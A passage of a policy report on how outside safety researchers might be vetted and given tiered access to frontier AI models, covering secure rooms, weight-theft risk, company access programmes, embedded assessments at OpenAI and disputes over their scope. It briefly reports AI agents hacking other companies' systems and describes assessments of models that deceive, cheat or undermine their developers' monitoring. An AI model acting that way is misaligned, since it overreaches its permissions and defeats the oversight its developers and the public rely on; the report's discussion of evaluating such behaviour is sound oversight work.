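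The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, rest more on expert opinion than on counts of real incidents. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. For a registry, the more serious problem is that the categories are too broad. Reading a few activations through an interface has the same theft rating as holding the weights, although only holding the weights gives the researcher the whole model. The matrix also puts ordinary queries in the same row as queries that reveal raw reasoning. A review panel could use it as a checklist of what might go wrong, but would have to estimate for itself how likely each problem is.

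The paper pairs each risk with countermeasures. To guard against theft, it recommends systems that block files from leaving, logs of everything the evaluator does, and contracts requiring the evaluator to destroy any data afterwards. To guard against stolen logins, it recommends physical security keys and an inspection of the evaluator's security before access begins. Logins should expire automatically, because people forget to cancel them. The company alone is responsible for most of the technical measures, and it shares responsibility with the evaluator for nearly all the procedures and contracts.

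### Secure rooms and remote interfaces

One way to let outsiders examine a model's internals while the weights stay with the company is a remote interface, through which researchers send instructions to the company's servers. In one design that Casper and colleagues describe, the researcher writes and corrects an analysis program on a mock version of the model, then submits it to the company, which runs it on the real model and returns the results.

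This works well for experiments that the researcher can plan in advance, but less well when each result determines the next step. Nobody has yet built an interface that is flexible, complete and secure. Charnock and colleagues add that some of the privacy technology is still too slow for very large models.

With secure-room access, the researcher works in a room on the company's premises, using a system that holds the weights. This gives more freedom than an interface and makes it harder to smuggle the model out. Casper and colleagues compare it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. The AI arrangement is weaker, because governments have agreed by treaty to admit those inspectors and no similar treaty obliges an AI company to admit researchers.

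Companies might object that visitors will leave knowing their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's staff. They are less sure that a company could hold outsiders to its rules as firmly as its own employees without some legal help.

Secure rooms would also favour researchers who live near the company or can afford to travel. Company staff could see what a visitor was looking for, which matters if it might embarrass the company. A room run by a government institute would keep company staff from watching, but the company would then have to send the model's weights to another site.

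### The risk of sending out copies

Every site with a copy of the weights is another place from which someone can steal them. Suppose that each site has a 1 per cent chance of losing its copy in any year, and that the sites' fortunes are independent of each other. The chance that a site keeps its copy safe is 0.99, so with n sites:

chance of at least one loss in a year = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of at least one loss in a year is about 5 per cent with five sites and about 39 per cent with fifty. If five sites keep their copies for five years, the chance rises to about 22 per cent.

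The 1 per cent figure is an illustration, and real sites would differ. If four sites have a 1 per cent risk and the fifth has a 10 per cent risk, the yearly chance of a loss rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. One careless laboratory can add more risk than all the others combined, and a determined thief will look for it.

Sites can fail together, which the assumption of independence ignores. They may use the same security software or cloud provider, so that one flaw exposes them all. If each site's risk stayed at 1 per cent, shared failures would lower the yearly chance of at least one loss. In the extreme case, where all fifty sites were always robbed on the same day, that chance would be only 1 per cent. But each site's risk would probably rise, because a flaw that opens fifty sites is worth far more effort to find than a flaw that opens one.

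A remote interface lets a company give more researchers access without making more copies of the model. Each new user adds another login that a thief might steal, but the company can cancel a login within minutes of noticing the theft.

An AI company cannot revoke a copy of a model's weights. WiCell's contract let it demand its cells back after a serious breach, and an AI company could put the same clause in an agreement with a university, but the clause would not bind a thief. Cells need a laboratory to keep them alive and can change if handled carelessly, whereas every copy of the weights is as good as the original. Anyone who has a copy can run it beyond the company's control and pass it on to any number of people. Even if the police found the thief, they could not be sure they had found every copy.

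The damage from a theft shrinks as open-weight models catch up, so a theft would do the most harm in the months just after a model is finished, which is also when safety research on it is most useful. A registry could at first allow Tier 4 work only in secure rooms. It could consider sending out copies once open-weight models had caught up, although by then many researchers could use those models instead.

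## What AI companies now grant to outside researchers

In autumn 2026, a few outside researchers gained the right to work inside AI companies on the companies' equipment, under conditions much like those of a secure room. Most outsiders have less access. Academics can apply for free queries to commercially available models, while cybersecurity defenders and drug developers can apply to use models that are not available to the public.

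### Free queries for researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers credits for querying their models through a programming interface. Researchers apply by describing a project on an online form, and company staff decide who gets the credits. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits per researcher, valid for a year. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is for work on AI safety and alignment, the study of whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

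The credits give researchers Tier 1 access, which lets them send ordinary queries to models that paying customers can also use. Because researchers see only what customers can see, the company has little reason to control what they publish.

How much research $1,000 buys depends on the experiment. If a short question and answer cost one cent, it would buy 100,000 of them, plenty for a study of how often a model refuses dangerous requests. If an AI agent cost $20 per long task, the same money would buy only 50 runs. Many recent worries about AI concern agents, so the cheapest form of access poorly suits some of the most urgent research.

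Credits also do not exempt researchers from a company's usage rules. A researcher who sends hundreds of dangerous requests may look like an attacker to the company's monitoring systems and could lose their account.

### Vetted programmes for security and biology

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group it chose, made up of 11 founding partners and more than 40 other organisations. Participants have Tier 1 access, meaning they can send queries to the model, which is unusually dangerous. When Anthropic announced the project in April 2026, it promised up to $100 million in credits to cover their use. Participants have a clear reason to delay publication, because a flaw in widely used software is dangerous until someone fixes it.

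OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, admits individuals as well as organisations. Security professionals prove their identity, and OpenAI relaxes some of the safeguards that would block their work. In April, OpenAI added a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests (Tier 2 access), for users who pass stricter checks. OpenAI said it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It set aside $10 million in credits for defenders, but most users pay the normal price.

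In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a biology model for drug discovery and related research. It offered the model to approved business customers in the United States, starting with companies such as Amgen and Moderna. Applicants had to show that they did legitimate research with a public benefit, had proper safety oversight, and could control which of their staff used the model.

In all three programmes, the company can end access whenever it chooses. All three are also limited for safety research because they admit people who want to use a model for other work, such as a bank looking for holes in its own software. A researcher who wants to study whether the model deceives its users has no obvious place in any of them.

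### METR's access at Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and examines how companies control them. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews in October 2026. METR's general policy has been to refuse payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits.

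The four-tier scale does not fully describe employee-level access, which can include documents, internal tools and conversations as well as models. Such access does not necessarily include Tier 4, because a company that guards its weights will not let most employees copy them.

In September, Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, made the case for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release, when training had finished. The paper argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures. For example, testers can't learn from querying the finished model whether the company's monitoring covers every copy in use.

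The argument is strong, though Apollo would benefit if companies accepted it. It supports access to particular records and systems more clearly than access to everything an employee can see. An assessor checking the monitoring needs to read its logs and talk to the people who run it, but probably doesn't need to see the company's sales plans.

METR published a report in early November on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the findings led some people in the field to call for new regulation. An outside organisation can evidently publish things about Anthropic that the company might find uncomfortable. But the report came out only three weeks after the news of METR's new access, so much of the work may have started earlier.

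### OpenAI's promise and its four pilots

OpenAI came under pressure to be more open after its AI agents hacked into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, including those of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

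Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. It also wanted them to test its safeguards with "grey box" access, which allows more than ordinary queries but less than a full view of the system. Companies would have time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could ask for redactions.

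This was already a broader task than OpenAI had described a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as model evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about abilities and safeguards. Under the new principles, outside assessments also cover whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case and whether the training rewarded deception.

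On 16 November, the company named its first four embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside an AI company under an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for the secure workplace, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The four organisations have different tasks:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
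- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is analysing their internals to help monitor and debug training. This is at least Tier 3 access.
- METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can query snapshots of the model from that run, which is Tier 2 access, and read records of what the model did.
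- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an assessment done mainly to produce a public report.

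METR's terms with OpenAI are a reasonable compromise on scope. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and change its methods as it learns more. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second project to test OpenAI's monitoring.

### The terms for Transluce and Apollo

Transluce is unusually open about the conditions of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's announcement. It states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. The table compares Transluce's terms with Apollo's, as given in Mowshowitz's quotations and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

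| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Models | A handful, including at least one that only OpenAI staff use | Selected public and unreleased models, and snapshots from training |
| Other material | Raw reasoning, some internal tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents | Training data, test results, monitoring records |
| Public reports | One, on released models only | Two |
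| Redactions OpenAI may request | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the assessor may say about limits | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | The conditions of the work, and how redactions affected the conclusions |

Transluce has Tier 2 access to the models for six weeks, or at most 30 working days. That compares well with the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues give for most evaluations. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

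OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check researchers before showing them an unreleased model, but this screening also lets it choose its own assessors. An outsider could not easily tell whether the company rejected someone for security reasons or to avoid an awkward critic. If a public panel did the screening, the company could still raise security concerns but would not make the final decision.

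Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and pays its own staff, while OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks. Without payment, Transluce has one less reason to please OpenAI, although it still needs the company's goodwill for the follow-up. The arrangement also limits the work to organisations with other income. A university researcher would need a grant, which public funders could usefully provide.

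The limits on publication are the weakest part of the agreement. Suppose a released model deceives its supervisors in 1 per cent of tests and a newer model, used only inside OpenAI, does so in 5 per cent. Transluce could publish the first figure but not the second, and readers might conclude that the problem was small when it was growing. Apollo argued for embedded assessment because serious risks can arise before release, so the restriction covers the models for which outside evidence would be most valuable. Transluce's announcement also does not make clear whether Transluce could publish the results if OpenAI later released the model.

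Ordinary redactions are less troubling because Transluce keeps editorial control and can say publicly if they significantly affected its conclusions, so readers would at least know that the evidence was incomplete. Apollo's terms go further and rule out redactions requested only because a finding looks bad. But most facts about an unreleased model are non-public, so a company can often find another reason to call an embarrassing fact confidential.

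If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee will also get the unredacted report, so someone with authority over OpenAI will see any results on internal models. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and Transluce mentions no outside body that could overrule it or would see the same report.

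Separate bargaining also leads to uneven terms. Apollo and Transluce have agreements with the same company for similar work, but their published conditions differ on redaction and on unreleased models. A small university group bargaining alone would probably get worse terms than either. With WiCell's stem cells, by contrast, any non-profit institution with an NIH grant could get the terms that the government had negotiated.

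### Apollo's complaint

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, Apollo publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

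OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision during their talks. Faisal (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, along with a memo from Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group. Nightingale thought the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims OpenAI had assigned to Apollo.

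Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages and promised "selected" models and "relevant" data for the first. A company could give very little and still claim to have kept to that wording.

Nightingale's objection is harder to dismiss, because the announced task was much wider than one part of one training run. Apollo was to assess, among other things, whether models had tried to undermine their developers' controls while OpenAI's staff were using them. Apollo cannot determine that from training records, because this behaviour happens after training. The complaint may prove premature if OpenAI intends to provide the other records in the second stage. Otherwise, Apollo cannot complete the assessment that OpenAI announced. The two sides were still talking on 5 December.

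Apollo's right to describe its working conditions was useful here, because without it the public might have learned of the problem only from the final report, or not at all. But Chen's reaction shows that an assessor who complains in public risks annoying the people who decide how much it will see next. A registry could lower that risk by recording the agreed models, records and dates at the start, so that an assessor could point to a missing item without a public quarrel.

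### Talking to employees, and the October dismissals

Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and none could read its internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need the system's logs or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing the claim. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

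It is fair to require confirmation, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. The rule on approaching assessors is harder to defend, because an employee who has noticed a problem may want to mention it quietly, and cannot do so if the assessor must first notify the company. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, but that helps only when the assessor knows whom to ask for.

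A dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety team members has made this more sensitive. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to independently audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed programmes on the safety team.

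*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the email for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove that access. In a joint letter, the three fired employees denied leaking to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR.

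OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on information. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also denied that it had punished the three employees for speaking about safety or had abandoned its commitments.

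The public evidence does not settle why OpenAI dismissed the employees. The company has not given its specific reasons, and the employees' accounts of what managers said to them are hard to check. The letter also warned that OpenAI might stop working with METR or give outside auditors much narrower access. That warning has so far proved partly right. OpenAI announced further assessments with METR in November, but Apollo now complains about the scope of its access, as the letter anticipated.

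Whatever the reasons, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. An engineer who has read Korbak's account and does not know exactly which conversations are allowed has a strong incentive to say as little as possible. If an approval listed the topics that named employees could discuss with an assessor, the employees would know what they could say, and the company could show that someone had broken a rule.

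### How these arrangements compare with a registry

The NIH published its 15 requirements before it listed any cell lines under the new rules, so suppliers could check their paperwork in advance. AI companies publish criteria mainly for their larger programmes. Security professionals can find out how to apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, and academics how to apply for credits. OpenAI's principles for assessors, as Constantin describes them, cover the conduct of an assessment and include little guidance on how to become an assessor.

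No AI company appears to publish a list of the researchers it has turned down. The closest thing to a public record of refusals is Transluce's promise to report which of its requests for further access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. That would be more informative than the NIH's list of rejected cell lines, which does not give reasons, but it will cover only requests from an organisation that OpenAI has already given access.

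An AI registry should probably not copy the NIH's list of refusals directly. The NIH lists cell lines, but an AI registry would be listing people, and a researcher named as unfit to use a dangerous model might struggle to find work. The registry could instead publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them, without names. Outsiders could then see, for instance, whether a company was rejecting most applicants on security grounds.

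Transluce's route to a board committee is the clearest appeal process in any of these arrangements, but it helps only after admission. Someone who is refused credits or is never invited to assess a model has no comparable way to appeal.

Researchers outside well-known organisations get the least access. They can send models ordinary queries, and individual security professionals can get a little more. But all four of OpenAI's embedded assessors are established organisations, and at least METR and Apollo had worked with the company before. Companies have good reasons to start with people they know, because checking a stranger takes time and a leak could be damaging. But university researchers told Bucknall and Trager that access could decide whether a project went ahead. A registry would be most useful to researchers whom companies don't know, because an independent panel could establish that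 they were competent and trustworthy before they had any connection with a company.

### Security work and alignment research

Access for security work is better organised than access for alignment research. Glasswing began with more than 50 organisations and up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI has a standing procedure for admitting thousands of security professionals. Alignment researchers who want more than ordinary queries have to negotiate individually. Only four outside organisations are known to have embedded access at OpenAI or Anthropic, and one of them, METR, works at both.

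These numbers make the difference look larger than it is, because the two groups need different things. Security teams mostly need a capable model that does not refuse their requests, which a company can supply to thousands of people through the same interface. Alignment researchers may need training records, monitoring logs and conversations with engineers, which someone has to arrange for each project. More security workers have access, but a handful of alignment researchers now have deeper access.

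The embedded assessments therefore give outside researchers deeper access, but they have hardly changed who can take part. Anthropic also runs a fellowship that pays outside researchers to spend several months on safety projects with guidance from its staff. It is the most open of the alignment programmes because individuals can apply. When it launched, though, Anthropic expected fellows to work mainly with open-weight models and public interfaces, so the fellowship provides money and advice more than access to restricted models.

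Tier 2 access is much easier to get for security work, for no obvious technical reason. OpenAI already checks the identity of individual security professionals and gives some of them a model that refuses less. It could offer a similar model to alignment researchers who passed the same checks and had secure computers, without giving them desks, documents or staff time. That would not be enough for the assessments that Apollo and METR want to do, but it would let researchers who are now limited to ordinary queries run many more kinds of experiments.

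## Deciding which researchers qualify

The stem-cell registry has no procedure for vetting researchers, but other systems do. The NIH decides which scientists may see the genetic records of research volunteers, and the US government checks everyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens. A European law gives approved researchers access to data held by online platforms. NTI, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has proposed similar checks for AI tools in biology.

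### Human genetic data

Since 2007 the NIH has stored genetic and medical data from research volunteers in dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. The records don't include names, but a genome can identify the person it came from. The NIH therefore releases individual records only to approved scientists for approved projects.

The applicant must be a senior scientist, roughly at the rank of a tenure-track professor, so a student must work under someone who qualifies. The applicant chooses the data sets, describes the planned study and names the colleagues who will use the data. An official with authority to bind the university then signs the application, which makes the university responsible for what its staff do.

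A data access committee of government employees reads the application, mainly to check that the study fits what the volunteers agreed to rather than to rank the science. If the volunteers consented only to diabetes research, the committee will turn down a study of schizophrenia, however promising. The NIH's stem-cell advisers reasoned the same way in 2009, when they recommended limiting Harvard's lines to the research the donors had agreed to.

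Approved scientists must keep the data on computers that meet a federal security standard. They may not try to identify a volunteer or share the data outside the project. After a year they report on their progress and apply to renew, or else close the project and destroy the data. The university has to report any breach, and the NIH can suspend or end access.

The university's signature and the yearly renewal would suit an AI registry. The NIH's enforcement is weaker, because scientists have usually downloaded the data and the NIH depends on the university to make sure they delete it. An AI company that keeps the model on its own servers can close a researcher's account.

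### Dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program oversees American laboratories that hold anthrax, Ebola virus and other agents that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the program, which approves the laboratory and the people separately.

A laboratory applies by listing the agents it wants to hold, the rooms it will use, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years. The laboratory needs further permission to receive an agent from another site or to run a few especially risky kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug doctors rely on to control it.

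Each person also needs clearance from the FBI. According to the FBI's instructions, a new applicant sends a form and two fingerprint cards. The bureau searches electronic records for grounds for refusal set by Congress, which include a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use and being in the country illegally. Clearance lasts three years. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must also assess the suitability of their own staff.

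At the end of 2024, 230 organisations and 8,902 people had approval. During that year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. People who know they would fail have little reason to apply, so the low refusal rate does not mean that the check is lax.

Organisations can wait much longer than that volume of approvals suggests. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program was reviewing 15 new applications from organisations, including two that dated from 2019. It approved one during the year, and the other applicant withdrew. Some of the delay may have come from laboratories that were still preparing their rooms. Feedback after an inspection is faster. In 2025 the programme took an average of 19 working days to issue a final report.

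Inspectors, who can arrive unannounced, made 196 visits in 2024. Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping. Laboratories also filed 273 reports of releases, mostly because a worker might have been exposed. None of the releases caused illness, and 190 of the reports came from laboratories outside the programme, which can come across a dangerous agent while testing a patient's sample.

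An AI registry could likewise approve sites and people separately. A university would have its secure computers inspected once, and each new team member would then need only an individual check. The loss figures would be harder to reproduce, because a laboratory can find a missing vial by counting, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place.

### Platform data in the European Union

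Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires private companies to open their data to researchers that a public authority has approved. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, not to AI companies as such.

Researchers apply to the Digital Services Coordinator, a national authority, in the country where the platform has its EU base. For many American companies that is Ireland. They can also apply through the coordinator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and passes the file on. To qualify, they must show that they:

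- belong to a research organisation;
- are independent of commercial interests, and disclose who funds the research;
- can keep the data secure and confidential;
- need the data they ask for, for as long as they ask for it;
- will study risks to society in the EU, or what the platform does about them;
- will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

Approval covers only the project in the application. Under detailed rules in force since October 2025, the coordinator has 80 working days to decide. It then sends the platform a request with a deadline.

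The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and may do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days. A platform that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to public data under another part of Article 40.

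Under this procedure, a company that refuses access must justify its decision to an outside party. In its pilot at OpenAI, by contrast, Transluce can request more access as the work goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The European timetable of 80 working days, nearly four months, is too slow to copy. A panel for AI access could save much of that time by clearing people and sites in advance, so that it had to review only the project in each new application.

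### Biological AI tools

NTI's January 2026 framework covers AI tools trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins. It is a proposal based on interviews and a workshop, so it has no record of refusals or breaches.

The developer first gives the tool one of four risk levels, according to how much it could help someone design a pathogen or toxin. The lowest level includes tools that predict whether two proteins will interact, and the highest includes models trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory results. Tools that work across many organisms or produce designs unlike anything in nature may also belong at a higher level.

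The developer then decides whether to hand over the whole model or let researchers use it through a controlled interface. Choosing the interface lowers the standard of proof by one step.

| Risk of the tool | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
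| High | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The checks also build up from one level to the next. For an "identified, legitimate" user, the developer checks for a working email address or phone number and a plausible link to a relevant institution or group. For a user who must also give a reason, the developer confirms the person's identity by video call or official document and looks for signs that they work in science, such as publications or conference talks. For a user who must have a specific project, the developer reads the grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

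These checks are fairly light. Companies that make DNA to order often go further when a customer wants a sequence resembling a pathogen's, by asking for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. NTI justifies the lighter checks on the grounds that software does not supply the physical material. That reasoning would not apply to a model that can break into computers, because the software can do the harm by itself.

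### The AEF-1 standard

A researcher can be honest and careful with secrets and still be too close to the company to judge it fairly. Of the four systems, only Article 40 makes independence from commercial interests a condition of approval, and it doesn't specify which ties are acceptable.

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that work on testing AI, published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. It covers whether evaluators work for the company they are assessing, what access the company gives them, and how open they are about the conditions of the work. Evaluators also have to disclose whether a competitor owns any of their organisation. AEF-1 includes access because an evaluator who sees only what the company selects cannot reach an independent conclusion. Transluce plans to use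 AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) adds firmer rules for researchers who work inside a company. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose its methods, its access and the terms of the work. Each company should also admit several organisations, so that outsiders can see where the evaluators disagree.

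Those conditions are hard to get. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, yet two months after the letter it accepted a ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal models.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's rules for evaluators are also too weak. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and job offers still under discussion. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who is offered a job at four times the salary while the evaluation is under way. AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's ownership but does not expressly bar a competitor's control. It is lenient about family and friends, and the evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

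A registry could easily close most of these gaps by asking about each tie on its application form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction.

### Criteria for an AI scheme

Together these systems supply most of what a review panel would need.

| Criterion | Evidence the panel could ask for | Nearest precedent |
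|---|---|---|
| Identity | An official document, checked on a video call | NTI's framework |
| Institutional responsibility | The signature of someone who can bind the organisation | NIH genetic data |
| Stated project | A plan that names the model, the tier and the experiments | NIH genetic data, Article 40 |
| Security | An inspected site and a duty to report incidents | Select agent programme |
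| Conflicts of interest | A declaration of funding, shares, family ties, and past, present and offered jobs | Article 40, AEF-1 |
| Publication | A promise to publish, and terms that allow it | Article 40 |
| Fitness for the tier | Similar work in the past, or a supervised trial | None close |

The stated project is likely to cause the most paperwork, because researchers change their plans when they find something unexpected. In 2024, the select agent programme approved 960 registration amendments that needed its review, and 551 of them changed an existing description of work. An AI panel would need a quick way to approve small changes. Otherwise researchers would write plans too vague to limit their work.

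Security requirements should depend on where the model runs. For Tier 3 work through an interface, the researcher has to protect a login and any results the company sends back. For Tier 4 work in a secure room, the company is responsible for most of the security. A university would need a full inspection only if it held a copy of the weights or ran a model's agents on its own computers.

A duty to publish has little effect if the company can block publication, so the panel should approve both the researcher and the terms of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and a narrow right for the company to redact sensitive information. The duty also has to allow the company time to fix any flaw the report describes.

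Published reports should describe the researchers too. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. The registry would already hold this information and could attach it to every study.

Fitness for the tier is the hardest criterion to judge. Someone who writes excellent test prompts may have no experience of reading a model's internals. A skilled team may also be too small for the task. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in summer 2026 investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the team had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The panel should therefore ask how many people will do the work and for how long.

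Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with graded certificates and endorsements for specialities. A panel could then accept a certificate in a skill such as security testing without examining that skill again. Newcomers would need some way to earn a certificate, such as a first project at a lower tier or under an approved researcher.

The checks an applicant needs depend partly on the model. Tier 1 access needs no panel if the model is on public sale, but for a model like Claude Mythos Preview it requires at least proof of identity and a reason for the request. NTI's rule of lowering the standard by one step for access through an interface makes sense only after someone has assessed the model.

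### Bias towards rich institutions and known names

Measures of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions. NTI acknowledges that its own framework disadvantages newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A two-person research group may do excellent work without the recognised email domain, grants office or security team that a famous university has.

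Several of NTI's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to weigh the evidence. Human judgement helps applicants with unusual records, but it also lets reviewers favour familiar names. A panel could reduce that risk by having some reviewers read the project plan without the applicant's name while others check identity and security. This would work less well in a small field, where reviewers may recognise a project from its description.

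Controlled interfaces help more, because the company supplies the computing and much of the security. NTI makes this point about biology, where a published model is of little use to someone without the skill or equipment to run it. But the company or a funder has to pay for the interface, and NTI's interviewees expected shared platforms to be expensive to set up and maintain. One stressed that access should be free or cheap for all legitimate users.

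### Foreign and independent researchers

Rules on institutions can shut out whole countries. Since April 2025 the NIH has barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its controlled genetic data, whatever the merits of the individual scientist. Export rules may also limit what an American company can show to a foreign national.

Eligible foreign researchers may still stay away from an American scheme. One of NTI's interviewees warned that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. A public list of approved researchers would increase that risk, so a registry should let people with a good reason keep their names off the public version.

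International cooperation does not by itself give every country equal access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines joint testing by a group of mostly high-income countries. Kenya had access through one of the group's exercises, with no published terms for how long the access would last or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends giving each participant the model and computing power directly, on written terms that last several years.

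The European procedure suggests another way to include foreign researchers. A researcher in Nairobi could apply to a Kenyan body, which would check the person's identity and institution and pass the file to the panel. The panel would still decide, but it would not have to judge an unfamiliar university from a distance. This would require a trusted body in each country, and some applicants have good reason not to trust their own government.

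Independent researchers have no institution to sign for them. Article 40 requires researchers who want a platform's non-public data to belong to a research organisation, so a freelance investigator cannot qualify alone. An AI registry could let a university or non-profit host them for one project and accept responsibility for the work. For the lower tiers, it could accept individuals without a host, as OpenAI already does for security professionals.

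### Capture by the companies

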